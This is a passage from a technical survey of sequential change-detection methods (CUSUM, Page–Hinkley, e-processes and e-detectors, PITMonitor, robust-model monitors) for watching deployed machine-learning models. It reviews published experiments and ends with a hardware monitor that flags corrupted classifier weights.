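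The experiments do show that retraining helps after a large change. In one artificial stream, every change reversed all the correct answers. A neural network that learned from the whole stream ended with an error rate of 48.9%, and one that was restarted after each detection ended with 1.9%. On electricity prices from New South Wales, a decision tree trained on the examples that the method selected had an error rate of 10.4% on the last day, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the earlier data. An exhaustive search over training periods, which used the test answers, found none that gave a lower error rate than the method's selection.

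These streams had only 1,000 examples between changes, too few to show a weakness that appears in longer streams. Suppose a classifier has a steady true error rate of 10% but happens to make only 90 mistakes in its first 1,000 predictions. The stored minimum is then $0.090+0.009=0.099$. As the running error rate settles at 10%, $p_i+s_i$ stays above this value, so the minimum never changes and the drift level remains at 11.7%. If the true error rate jumps to 30% after 10,000 predictions, $p_i+s_i$ takes about 760 more predictions to reach the drift level. If the jump comes after 100,000 predictions, it takes about 8,800. A CUSUM designed for the same change, with a mean time to false alarm of at least a million predictions, takes about 90 predictions to detect it, however long it has been running.

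The *Page–Hinkley test*, another common choice for this task, is closer to the CUSUM. It adds up how far each observation $x_i$ exceeds the running mean $\bar{x}_i$ by more than a tolerance $\delta$:

$$m_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i - \bar{x}_i - \delta\right).$$

The test raises an alarm when $m_n$ rises a threshold $\lambda$ above its lowest value so far. If the operator knows the healthy rate and uses it instead of the running mean, the test is exactly the Bernoulli CUSUM with a reference rate of $p_0+\delta$, and all the earlier guarantees hold. For the camera, whose healthy rate is 1.03%, setting the reference rate to 0.2 and $\lambda$ to 2.8 gives the earlier CUSUM with scores of +4 and −1 and a threshold of 14.

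The guarantee no longer holds when the reference rate is a running mean. Early in the stream, a few chance errors can shift the mean a long way. After a change, the mean also includes the new errors, so it gradually rises, and a slow deterioration may never push the sum to its threshold. Users often choose $\delta$ and $\lambda$ by trial on past data, which gives no stated false-alarm rate either.

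Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) complained in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* that most drift detectors gave the user no way to control false positives. If a detector reports five changes in 500 observations and nobody knows its false-alarm rate, all five could be false, since a rate of one per 100 observations would produce that many.

Ross and colleagues' own method keeps a weighted average of recent errors, in which the newest observation has a weight of 0.2 and all older weights shrink by a fifth with each new observation. It raises an alarm when this average exceeds the long-run error rate by $L$ standard deviations. They used simulations to find which $L$ gives a chosen mean time to false alarm at each error rate, then fitted a formula so that the monitor can adjust $L$ as its estimate of the error rate changes. The published formulas need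 checking before use. Rarer false alarms require a higher $L$, but at an error rate of 10%, the formula for a mean of 1,000 observations gives $L=1.9$ and the one for a mean of 100 gives $L=2.2$.

Even with correct limits, the approach assumes independent errors and a correct answer immediately after each prediction. A bank may wait weeks to hear that a payment was fraudulent, and during that time the detector has nothing to count. (Later monitors look for signs of trouble that need no correct answers.)

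### Neural networks as the source of the evidence

Researchers had already applied change detectors to neural networks in the 2000s. Gama and colleagues used a network as a test case. So did Alippi and Roveri in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Classifiers* (2008), where they altered the weights of a small satellite-image classifier partway through a data stream. They pointed out that a CUSUM needs the distributions before and after the change, which are rarely available. Their test averages the data in blocks, because such averages are roughly normal whatever the distribution of the raw data. It estimates the healthy mean and variance from an initial stretch and checks for departures beyond a confidence interval around them.

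Alippi and Roveri set the alarm threshold at the highest value the sum reaches during that initial stretch. This is convenient, but if the system stays healthy for another stretch of the same length, there is about a 50% chance that the sum will exceed the old maximum and cause a false alarm.

In *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) averaged the activity of the layer just before the network's output over batches of 16 images and measured how far each average lay from that of the training images. This gives one number per batch and does not require the images' correct labels. In each of 15 scenarios, the first 59 batches contained one kind of image, such as animals. A second kind, such as plants, then replaced it, either at once or gradually over 21 batches.

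They applied a change-point model to these numbers. It works like the split-and-compare method described earlier for an unknown healthy rate, but accepts measurements instead of yes/no flags. Its limits keep the chance of a false alarm the same at every step, given no earlier false alarm. As a baseline, they repeatedly used an ordinary significance test to compare the two halves of a sliding window of 40 batches.

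| Gradual change, 15 scenarios | Change-point model | Repeated significance test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, Kullback–Leibler distance | 19.6 batches | 14.3 batches |
| False alarms, Kullback–Leibler distance | 0 | 6 |
| Mean delay, cosine distance | 18.1 batches | 12.6 batches |
| False alarms, cosine distance | 0 | 32 |

The sequential method raised no false alarms but took about five batches longer. A delay of 19.6 batches is about 314 images, and by then more than 90% of the images in a batch were of the new kind. After a sudden change, the delay was about 7 batches.

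The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of how the method would perform in long-term monitoring. If the chance of a false alarm is a constant $\alpha$ per step, one occurs every $1/\alpha$ batches on average, so the 5% given in the algorithm's outline would produce one every 20 batches. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 35 healthy tests in each of 15 runs would be about two in a trillion. The actual limits must have been much stricter, but 59 healthy batches per run are too few to show how strict. Ackerman and colleagues' method also assumes a healthy initial period and independent batches. Batches drawn at random from an image collection are independent, but batches from a camera may not be.

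Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) went back to yes/no flags in *Zero-bias Deep Neural Network for Quickest RF Signal Surveillance*. Aircraft broadcast their identity by radio without cryptographic proof, so an impostor can transmit under a false name. Liu and colleagues trained a network to recognise 28 aircraft by small peculiarities in their signals, and used signals from 100 other aircraft as the abnormal cases.

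A classifier of this kind always assigns a signal to one of the aircraft it was trained on, even if the signal comes from a different aircraft. The check for unknown aircraft uses the centre of each known aircraft's signals in the network's internal representation, and the largest angular distance from that centre among that aircraft's correctly classified training signals. A signal that lies outside this distance for every known aircraft is flagged as abnormal, and the flags feed a CUSUM. The paper's formula for the flag has the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round for this purpose.

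Liu and colleagues report that a version of the check with a fixed threshold on the matching score flags 20% of familiar signals and misses 5% of unfamiliar ones. Used alone, it gives a false alarm on average once every five familiar signals. If the flags are independent, these rates correspond to 1.34 nats of evidence per impostor signal, so a CUSUM with a mean time to false alarm of at least a million signals should need only about ten signals to detect an impostor.

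Liu and colleagues compared the CUSUM with a weighted average and a sliding window in simulations, not on recorded signals, using a healthy flag rate of 40%. The sliding window was always slowest. The weighted average had the shortest mean delay, but the CUSUM did better in the worst case. The comparison can't show which rule is best because it covers a range of thresholds for each rule without matching their false-alarm rates.

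They did try to predict the unknown flag rates from a network's training accuracy $a$. On handwritten digits and aircraft signals, the rates were roughly $1-a$ for familiar inputs and $0.2+0.77a$ for abnormal ones. A network with 95% training accuracy should then flag about 5% of familiar inputs and 93% of abnormal ones. The first relation may carry over to other systems, but the second is harder to trust because the flag rate during a fault depends on how much the abnormal inputs differ from familiar ones, which accuracy on familiar inputs can't measure.

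Mainuddin, Duan and Dong (2024) applied an SPRT to neural-network flags in *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, using recorded traffic from seven household devices, including a doorbell, a thermostat and several security cameras. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, and it reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly. They trained one autoencoder on each device's normal traffic and flagged any data packet whose reconstruction error was more than one standard deviation above the mean. After each healthy result, the SPRT restarts from zero, so monitoring continues.

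The SPRT used the same settings as the 2004 port-scan detector, so it again raises an alarm when flagged packets outnumber unflagged ones by four. On traffic from devices infected by two kinds of malware, it needed 4.1 to 5.6 packets on average. An older method, a majority vote over a fixed window, needed 20 to 82 packets but was slightly more accurate on every device.

Mainuddin and colleagues report that the SPRT reduced the false-positive rate from an average of 3.57% for single flags to about 0.5%. If the lower figure is the share of tests that end in a false alarm, false alarms per packet would fall by more than a factor of seven, because a test on a healthy device lasts a little over four packets. They would come about every 860 packets instead of every 28, which is still far too often for a device that sends packets all day.

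Their other results cast some doubt on the 0.5%. For one security camera, the system detected every attack and had an accuracy of 95.7%. Nearly all the errors must then be false positives, which implies a false positive rate of at least 4%, but the highest rate they report for any device is 2.07%. The two sets of figures may measure different things.

Even at face value, the 0.5% false-alarm rate is far higher than independent flags would produce. The device with the most false flags had 11.2% of its healthy packets flagged, and if those flags were independent, fewer than 0.03% of its tests would end in a false alarm. The rate is probably higher because each packet's features summarise the traffic over periods of up to a minute. Successive packets share most of that history, so one unusual moment can cause a run of flags, and four in a row are enough for an alarm.

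## From 2018: false-alarm guarantees that hold at every moment

The exact false-alarm figures in the earlier sections assume that healthy flags are independent and that the operator knows their rate. The healthy flags from the household devices probably were not independent. From about 2018, statisticians used an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 to develop guarantees that need neither assumption.

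### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality applies to a gambler who starts with one unit of money, never borrows, and has no advantage in any game. Let $E_n$ be the gambler's money after $n$ games. Whatever has happened so far, the expected value of $E_{n+1}$ is at most $E_n$. The probability that the gambler ever reaches $c$ units is then at most $1/c$.

To prove it, let the gambler stop on first reaching $c$, or after $n$ games if that hasn't happened by then. Since no game gives an advantage, the expected amount at that point is at most 1. A gambler who has reached $c$ holds at least $c$, and any other gambler holds at least zero, so

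$$c\;\mathbb{P}(\text{reaching } c \text{ within } n \text{ games}) \le 1.$$

This is true for every $n$, so it remains true without any limit on the number of games.

Someone who plays such games forever therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever turning one unit into 100. Wald's change-of-measure argument gives the same bound for a likelihood ratio, but Ville's proof needs no second hypothesis and no assumptions about the order or independence of the games.

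### An e-process for flags

To use the inequality in a monitor, let an imaginary gambler bet on flags. Each flag multiplies the gambler's money by $a$, and each unflagged inference multiplies it by a smaller number $b$. At a flag rate of $p_0$, the bet is fair if

$$p_0\,a + (1-p_0)\,b = 1.$$

If we set $p_1 = a p_0$, the two multipliers become the likelihood ratios $p_1/p_0$ and $(1-p_1)/(1-p_0)$, so choosing a fair bet on flags is the same as choosing a fault flag rate. For the weakest harmful weight corruption, each flag multiplies the money by 64.6 and each unflagged inference multiplies it by 0.338.

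Now let $q$ be the true probability that the next inference carries a flag, given all the flags so far. The expected multiplier is

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,b = 1 - (p_0-q)(a-b),$$

which is at most 1 whenever $q \le p_0$. The flags need not be independent, and $q$ may change from one inference to the next. The operator needs only an upper limit on the healthy flag rate, not its exact value.

Under this condition, the gambler's money is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most one at any stopping time while the system is healthy. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, stress that this guarantee is separate from how quickly a test detects a fault. For example, a gambler who never bets satisfies Ville's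 inequality but never detects a fault.

The condition still rules out a good deal. If a flagged frame raises the chance of a flag in the next healthy frame to 30%, then $p_0$ has to be at least 30%, even if only 1% of healthy frames carry flags overall. (Clustering of this kind is a common reason for the guarantee to fail in practice.)

A cautious limit also slows detection. Suppose again that the camera's healthy flag rate is 1.03% by day and 5% at night, and the operator sets $p_0$ to 5% at all hours. The information per inference falls from 2.41 to 1.37 nats for the weight corruption and from 0.234 to 0.054 nats for unfamiliar images. Reaching the threshold of 13.8 nats, used earlier for a mean time to false alarm of a million inferences, then takes about 10 inferences instead of 6 for the corruption and about 255 instead of 59 for the unfamiliar images.

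### When the fault flag rate is unknown

The gambler can divide the money among several bets, each designed for a different fault flag rate. Expected values add, so the total is still an e-process. With $k$ equal shares, the total is at least $1/k$ of what the gambler would have after putting all the money on the best bet. Not knowing which bet is best therefore lowers the logarithm of the total by at most $\ln k$ nats.

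For example, four equal shares could cover fault flag rates of 5%, 15%, 40% and 80%. This split loses at most 1.39 nats, plus a small amount when the true rate falls between two of the assumed ones. The table shows how many inferences it takes to gather 13.8 nats once a fault begins, ignoring overshoot.

| True fault flag rate | Bet on the true rate | Mixture of four bets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 345 | 379 |
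| 13.6% (unfamiliar images) | 59 | 65 |
| 25% | 23 | 27 |
| 66.5% (weight corruption) | 5.7 | 6.4 |

The mixture is 10% to 17% slower than a bet on the true rate. A single bet on the corruption's rate loses on average when the fault is instead unfamiliar images.

All the assumed rates must be above $p_0$, because a bet on a lower rate pays when flags are rare and so would earn money on a system whose healthy rate is below the limit. The gambler also can't pick the best bet afterwards. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, warn that replacing the average over bets with the maximum generally destroys the guarantee.

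They also give a method for choosing the assumed rates and their shares, with a limit on the total extra evidence needed. For fault flag rates between 5% and 95%, the alarm needs at most 19.3 nats of evidence by their formula, compared with 13.8 when the rate is known, so the main part of the delay is at most 40% longer.

Another approach is to estimate the fault's flag rate from earlier flags and use that estimate to bet on the next inference. This is valid because the gambler fixes each bet before seeing the flag, so without a fault the bet's expected multiplier is at most 1 as long as the estimate stays above $p_0$. Learning the rate from $n$ inferences, instead of knowing it in advance, lowers the gambler's log wealth by roughly $\tfrac12\ln n$ nats plus a small constant, or a little over 2 nats for 60 inferences.

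In long-term monitoring, adaptive bets that use the whole record react slowly to a fault. After a day of healthy operation, their estimate of the flag rate is close to the healthy rate, and it takes a great many new flags to move it. Using only the last $m$ inferences solves this problem but adds $m$ to Shin and colleagues' upper bound on the worst-case delay.

In *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) bet on the labels that a classifier assigns to successive inputs. They have past examples of normal data and of several alternatives, but do not know the distribution of any of them. They bet that each new label will be the most frequent one so far rather than the normal one. If inputs of each kind receive their own label more often than any other, the lifetime false-alarm probability is at most $\alpha$, and the test is certain to detect an alternative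 eventually.

With only two labels, this assumption means that the healthy flag rate is below 50% and the fault flag rate is above it. The weight corruption meets it, but with a limit of 50% instead of 1.03%, the best bet yields only 0.055 nats per inference instead of 2.41. Unfamiliar images have a flag rate of 13.6% and don't meet the assumption, so even a rough limit on the healthy rate is worth having.

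### E-detectors: a new bet at every inference

An e-process that starts once is as slow to detect a late fault as Wald's test without a lower boundary, so Shin and colleagues give the gambler one new unit of money per inference and let all the bets run side by side. The total after $n$ inferences is

$$M_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Lambda_n^{(j)},$$

where $\Lambda_n^{(j)}$ is the current value of the unit that the gambler received at inference $j$.

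The false-alarm guarantee follows from counting the money. On a healthy system, each unit is worth at most one on average whenever the monitor stops, and a monitor that stops at inference $T$ has received $T$ units. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[M_T] \le \mathbb{E}[T].$$

Shin and colleagues call any process with this property at every stopping time an *e-detector*. If the alarm sounds at the time $T$ when $M_n$ first reaches $\gamma$, then $M_T \ge \gamma$, so the mean time to false alarm $\mathbb{E}[T]$ is at least $\gamma$. If the alarm might never sound, the mean is infinite, so the bound still holds.

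When all the bets use the same multiplier $e_n$ at inference $n$, the monitor can store one number and update it by

$$M_n = e_n\,(M_{n-1}+1).$$

With likelihood ratios as multipliers, this is exactly the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion. Replacing the sum over start times with the maximum gives

$$M_n = e_n\,\max(M_{n-1},1),$$

and the logarithm of this quantity, with negative values set to zero, is Page's CUSUM. The maximum never exceeds the sum, so it is an e-detector too. The old guarantee for a CUSUM with threshold $h = \ln\gamma$ thus survives without independence, provided the flag probability given the past never exceeds $p_0$.

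Lorden's parallel tests are another special case. Each test counts as a bet worth nothing until the test rejects, and $1/\alpha$ from then on. Lorden's proof required independent observations and the same test at every start, but the betting argument requires neither. It also leads to a faster rule, which adds up the values of the bets. Lorden's rule raises an alarm only when a single test has enough evidence to reject, while the sum can reach the threshold when several bets are each part of the way there.

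Shin and colleagues advise using the sum when the healthy distribution may vary over time, because it is never slower than the maximum at the same threshold and they see no reliable way to calculate a lower threshold for the CUSUM. For yes/no flags, that threshold can be calculated. We can model each inference as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and raising a flag if the number is below $q$, the flag probability given the past, which is at most $p_0$ in a healthy system. An imaginary system that uses the same numbers but flags those below $p_0$ has independent flags, which include every flag of the real system. Since an extra flag can only bring an alarm forward, the real system cannot raise its alarm before the imaginary one. The exact mean times calculated earlier for independent flags are therefore still guaranteed minimums. For example, the CUSUM with scores of +4 and −1 and a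 threshold of 14 still runs for an average of at least 8.2 million inferences before a false alarm.

For the delay, Shin and colleagues assume that the flags during the fault are independent with a constant rate. With $I$ for the information per inference and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the log-likelihood ratio during the fault, the worst-case delay is at most

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2}{I^2} + 1.$$

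At a guaranteed mean of a million inferences, this gives firm upper limits of 7.8 inferences for the weight corruption and 76 for unfamiliar images.

### The Bernoulli case: a basketball team

For yes/no data, Shin and colleagues write the multiplier as

$$\frac{e^{\lambda X_n}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}},$$

where $X_n$ is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. This is the likelihood ratio again, and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the factor by which the fault raises the odds of a flag. For the weight corruption, $\lambda$ is 5.25.

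Their example treats each win of the Cleveland Cavaliers as a flag, over eight basketball seasons from 2010 to 2018. They assume that before the change, the team's chance of winning its next game, given its earlier results, could vary with form and injuries but was never above 49%. They use a mixture of 69 bets to look for a rise to between 51% and 90%. The guaranteed mean time between false alarms is 1,000 games, which is more than 12 seasons. Both the sum and the maximum raise the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

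In practice, the test is of little use at the lower end of that range. At a true winning rate of 51%, each game adds only 0.0008 nats on average, so reaching the required 6.9 nats would take more than 8,000 games, or about a century of seasons. The alarm came because the team improved by much more than that.

Shin and colleagues also simulated independent data whose rate rose from 50% to 60%, and set a target of 500 observations between false alarms. A CUSUM given both rates and an exact threshold had a worst average delay of 91 observations. The figure was 124 for a method that also had an exact threshold but estimated the new rate separately for every possible start time. The sum of bets used the general threshold of 500 and assumed only that the new rate was between 51% and 99%, but it still performed well, and it detected late changes faster than the CUSUM did.

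Part of that success comes from the short target. A bet on a rate barely above the healthy one stays close to one unit, so after 400 healthy observations, 400 such bets add up to about 400 units, already close to the 500 needed for an alarm. With a target of a million inferences and a fault in the first few minutes, the sum would still be far from the threshold when the fault began. Lorden's formula is also inaccurate for the short target. It would give a delay of 309 observations, but the CUSUM needed only 91.

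### Lifetime guarantee or mean time to false alarm

An e-detector guarantees a mean time to false alarm because the gambler keeps receiving new money. If the gambler instead has a single unit to divide among all possible start times, Ville's inequality applies to the total, including money not yet staked. In the table, $w_j$ is the share for a bet that starts at inference $j$. The last column gives the evidence required for one bet to trigger an alarm on its own.

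| Money for a bet that starts at inference $j$ | Alarm at | Guarantee for a healthy system | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\gamma$ | Mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$ | $\ln\gamma$ |
| $1/H$, for the first $H$ inferences | $1/\alpha$ | Probability of at most $\alpha$ within $H$ inferences | $\ln(H/\alpha)$ |
| $w_j$, with all shares adding up to 1 | $1/\alpha$ | Lifetime probability of at most $\alpha$ | $\ln\big(1/(\alpha w_j)\big)$ |

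Shares that add up to 1 over an endless stream must shrink towards zero, so a bet that starts late begins with very little money and needs more evidence. Shin and colleagues point out that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the fault's start time, so the worst-case delay has no upper limit.

No rule with a lifetime guarantee can avoid this. The guarantee makes the mean time to false alarm infinite, so by Lorden's bound the worst-case delay must be infinite too. The total false-alarm probability $\alpha$ is spread over all future hours, so an hour in the distant future gets a tiny share of it, and raising an alarm then requires a lot of evidence.

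The shares determine how quickly the delay grows. The common choice $w_j = 1/\big(j(j+1)\big)$ gives the rising threshold described earlier, which is 36.8 nats at the ten-millionth inference if $\alpha = 1\%$. Shares proportional to $1/\big(n\ln^2 n\big)$, with $n=j+1$, also have a finite sum but shrink more slowly. They lower the threshold there to 27.0 nats, which reduces the delay for unfamiliar images from about 158 inferences to 116.

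For a camera, even the first choice gives a short delay. After ten years of continuous video, or about 9.5 billion inferences, a fault has to produce 50.5 nats of evidence to raise the alarm. That takes 21 inferences for the weight corruption and 216, or 7 seconds, for unfamiliar images. The lack of a worst-case limit matters more when observations are infrequent or carry little evidence. If each observation is a daily report carrying 0.234 nats, collecting 216 of them takes seven months.

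A lifetime guarantee makes an alarm easier to interpret. A monitor with a finite mean time to false alarm will eventually raise one even if nothing is ever wrong. If the lifetime probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, an alarm at any age means that either the system no longer meets the healthy condition or an event has occurred that happens in at most one healthy device in a hundred. In a fleet of 10,000 healthy cameras, an average of at most 100 would ever raise a false alarm. If those cameras instead had a mean time to false alarm of exactly a million inferences and restarted after each alarm, they would produce about 26,000 false alarms a day.

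That comparison is partly unfair, because the owner of such a fleet would choose a longer mean time to false alarm. The mean time also suits operators who restart the monitor after each alarm, whereas the lifetime guarantee covers the time after a restart only if the operator accepts a further risk of $\alpha$. Under the lifetime guarantee, faults also take longer to detect in an old system than in a new one, and old hardware may be more likely to fail. Wang and Xie describe most existing procedures as attempts to balance the mean time to false alarm against the mean delay, which requires both to be finite.

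A fixed horizon is a reasonable compromise for systems with regular servicing. To keep the false-alarm probability within 1% over a year, the camera's monitor needs 25.3 nats, whichever day the fault begins. The delays are about 10 inferences for the weight corruption and 108 for unfamiliar images, half as long as under the lifetime guarantee after ten years. If the operator renews the guarantee at each annual service, the total false-alarm probability over ten years is at most about 10%.

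### PITMonitor: a lifetime guarantee for calibration

Two monitors published in 2026 have lifetime guarantees. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents the first, PITMonitor, which checks whether a model's stated uncertainty is still as reliable as it was. It is designed for models that predict a whole probability distribution, such as "about 20 degrees, give or take 2". Once the true outcome arrives, the monitor records the probability the model had assigned to values at or below it, called the *probability integral transform*, or PIT. A perfectly calibrated model's PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, while an overconfident model produces too many near the two ends.

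PITMonitor doesn't require an even spread, only a stable one. It ranks each new PIT among all those so far. If the PITs are independent and all follow the same distribution, every rank is equally likely, whatever that distribution is. The monitor divides the possible ranks into 100 bins and bets on the bins that have been most common so far. It splits its starting money among start times with the shares $w_t = 1/\big(t(t+1)\big)$, so the update is

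$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1}+w_t).$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, except that the amount added at each step shrinks over time. If the alarm is raised when the statistic reaches 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 predictions before a change and 2,500 after. A small neural network, trained on data from before the change, made the predictions. The table compares PITMonitor with three older detectors, all run with the default settings of a software library. One of these, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent data and shortens it when the older and newer parts differ.

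| Detector | False alarms in 2,500 healthy predictions | Mean delay, abrupt change | Mean delay, gradual change | Mean delay, change that starts locally and spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| Drift Detection Method | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

PITMonitor detected the change in every run where it had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN did too, and it was much faster and raised fewer false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the false-alarm probability over the whole stream. If its false alarms continued at the same rate, that probability would pass 5% after about 14,000 healthy predictions. The experiment stopped at 2,500, so it can't show whether this happens. Page–Hinkley's short delays come from the 0.4% of runs that reached the change without a false alarm, and its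 false-alarm rate mainly shows that the default threshold was wrong for these data.

Late changes are harder for PITMonitor to detect than its shrinking shares alone would explain. Its bets depend on a record of all past ranks, which a long healthy period fills with evenly spread values. Suppose that after 100,000 stable predictions, the outcomes suddenly all land in the upper half of the predicted distribution. A gambler who knew this pattern would double the money each time and reach the required 26 nats in 38 predictions. PITMonitor needs roughly 2,300, because it has to learn the pattern from a record in which the new ranks are at first a tiny minority. The new PITs also join the reference set for later ranks, so the evidence weakens over time. Farran acknowledges that the monitor may never raise an alarm after a long stable period, and suggests using fewer bins or periodically clearing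 the record.

PITMonitor can also raise an alarm when the model's calibration improves, because that changes the PITs too. Comparing the PITs from before and after the change shows whether calibration got better or worse. The monitor also estimates when the change began. Its mean error was 1.2 predictions for abrupt changes and 6.8 for gradual ones, but about 1,800 for changes that spread in stages, because the estimate usually picks the strongest stage rather than the first.

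### Monitors for robust stochastic models

The second design monitors the environment in which a system acts. Engineers can prove that a robot or a controller is safe by analysing a model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The proof applies only if the real environment behaves as the model does. A single set of learned probabilities is almost certainly slightly wrong, so engineers often use a *robust model*, which gives a range for each probability. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) built monitors that raise an alarm when the environment's probabilities fall outside those ranges.

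Their gambler bets on the next state. A bet is acceptable if its expected multiplier is at most 1 under every set of probabilities the model allows. In one example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells, and the model gives each move a 65% to 85% chance of success. A failed move takes the agent the other way. The actual success rate is 95% for moves to the right and 55% for moves to the left, because of a wind from the left.

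For moves to the right, a success is like a flag with $p_0 = 85\%$. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is acceptable, since its expected multiplier is at most $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$. In the wind it gains

$$0.95\ln 1.1 + 0.05\ln 0.4 = 0.045$$

nats per step on average, so an agent that always moves right triggers an alarm at 20 units after about 67 steps. Another acceptable bet multiplies the money by $1/0.85$ after a success and by zero after a failure. Its expected multiplier in the wind is 1.12, but the gambler loses everything at the first failure. The right aim is therefore to maximise the average logarithm of the multiplier, which for flags is the information per inference.

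For some hypotheses, no sequence of acceptable bets can ever gain money, even though other valid e-processes can detect departures from the hypothesis. Kurečka and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen with a broad class of robust models, including those that give a range for each probability. For these models, if a monitor has a lifetime guarantee, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that always raises its alarm no later, so a designer can consider only betting monitors without delaying detection.

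The choice of bets strongly affects detection time. The next table gives average detection times on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that chooses left 90% of the time and an alarm at 20 units.

| What the monitor bets on | Steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities (a reference that no real monitor could match) | 130 |
| The agent's position before and after each move | 350 |
| How well the outcome agrees with the model's prediction | 1,200 |
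| Separately estimated probabilities for each cell and action | 2,100 |

The last monitor has to learn the wind's effect separately in each cell. The one that scores the model's predictions learns quickly, but it uses only how probable the outcome was, not which way the agent went. If the agent chooses left and right equally often, this monitor cannot detect the wind, because outcomes with a predicted probability of 25% then happen exactly 25% of the time overall. The position-based monitor would need only about 175 steps if its best bet were known in advance, so learning the bet doubles the delay.

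The design that Kurečka and colleagues recommend divides the money among 300 randomly chosen bets, each based on a few features of the possible next states. They prove that an ideal version, with infinitely many bets, falls behind the best single bet by at most an amount that grows with the logarithm of time. The bound is loose at practical settings. With three features of size up to 3, it allows a loss of about 28 nats after 1,000 steps, while an alarm at 20 units needs a gain of only 3 nats.

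The experiments are therefore the better evidence. They covered 925 combinations of environment and model, each with 300 runs of 10,000 steps. In every combination where the model was correct, fewer than 5% of the runs ended in a false alarm. Where the model was wrong, a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. The recommended monitor missed 5.0% of these, the monitor that scores predictions missed 15.8%, and the one that estimates every probability separately missed 21.5%. In the grid environments, adding the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of detections.

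In these runs the model was wrong from the first step. The monitors start betting only once, with one unit, so they are much slower to detect a later change. In the line example, suppose the agent always moves right and the air is still for the first 1,000 steps, during which 75% of moves succeed. The bet with multipliers of 1.1 and 0.4 loses 158 nats. Once the wind rises, it needs about 3,600 steps to recover and trigger the alarm, instead of 67. Starting a new bet at every step, with the same shrinking shares as PITMonitor, would keep the lifetime guarantee and reduce the delay to about 380 steps.

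## Neural networks, 2020 to 2026: corrupted weights, unfamiliar inputs and missing labels

A sequential test can only use the evidence in the flags, so how quickly it raises an alarm depends on what the per-inference check measures. The flags in the running example come from TERMon, a hardware monitor that detects harmful weight corruption well but most input changes poorly.

### How TERMon produces a flag

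Sateesan and Dushku chose eight measurements that a small circuit could calculate while the data stream past.

| Where | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Input image | Mean and standard deviation of the pixel values |
| First convolutional layer | Mean activation, and the share of activations that are zero |
| First fully connected layer | Largest activation |
| Output | Highest class probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) |

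The classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as ships and frogs, and gets 84.0% of them right. TERMon has a separate set of ranges for each class and flags an inference if any of the eight measurements falls outside its range for the predicted class. The ranges come from 50,000 training images, about 5,000 per class, so only about three images lie beyond each end of a range. Even so, the flag rate on new clean images was close to the intended 1%.

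TERMon checks each measurement separately because many faults show up in only one or two of them. A corrupted weight, for example, mainly produces unusually large activations, and a combined score can average such a deviation away. When Sateesan and Dushku severely reduced the images' contrast, the standard deviation of the pixels alone detected 82.4% of them, while a combined distance over all eight measurements detected 27.6%.

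To simplify the check, the circuit compares each measurement with 20 stored limits, the lower and upper ends of the ranges for all ten classes. The 160 results form a pattern of ones and zeros. For each class, the circuit stores which bits must be one, which must be zero and which don't matter, and it checks the pattern against all ten sets of requirements at once. This gives the same result as a numerical range check and takes two clock cycles, or about 15 billionths of a second at the circuit's top speed. A three-bit register holds the last three flags. When at least two are ones, the circuit interrupts the processor and signals an external safety controller.

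The limits must match the ends of the ranges. With equally spaced limits, the flag rate for one harmful corruption fell from 66.6% to 2.0%, and no sequential test could have made up for that loss of evidence.

In the prototype, software on the board's processor still calculates the eight measurements, so the hardware makes only the final decision independently of that software. Sateesan and Dushku exclude attacks on the measurements from their threat model.

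### Thirty-six corrupted models

To test TERMon, Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in the classifier's weights and measured the accuracy and the flag rate after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips. They ran the test three times with 32-bit weights and three times with 8-bit floating-point weights. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with the flag rate in brackets. "None" means a loss of at most 0.2 points and a flag rate of 0.9% to 1.1%.

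| Flips | 32-bit, series 1 | 32-bit, series 2 | 32-bit, series 3 | 8-bit, series 1 | 8-bit, series 2 | 8-bit, series 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| 10 | None | 72.7 (100%) | None | None | None | None |
| 50 | 49.6 (66.6%) | 72.7 (100%) | None | None | None | None |
| 100 | 49.6 (66.5%) | 72.7 (100%) | None | 73.8 (100%) | None | None |
| 200 | 49.6 (66.6%) | 73.3 (100%) | None | None | None | 73.8 (100%) |
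| 500 | 61.8 (81.4%) | 73.3 (100%) | 73.7 (100%) | 73.8 (100%) | 73.8 (100%) | 73.8 (100%) |

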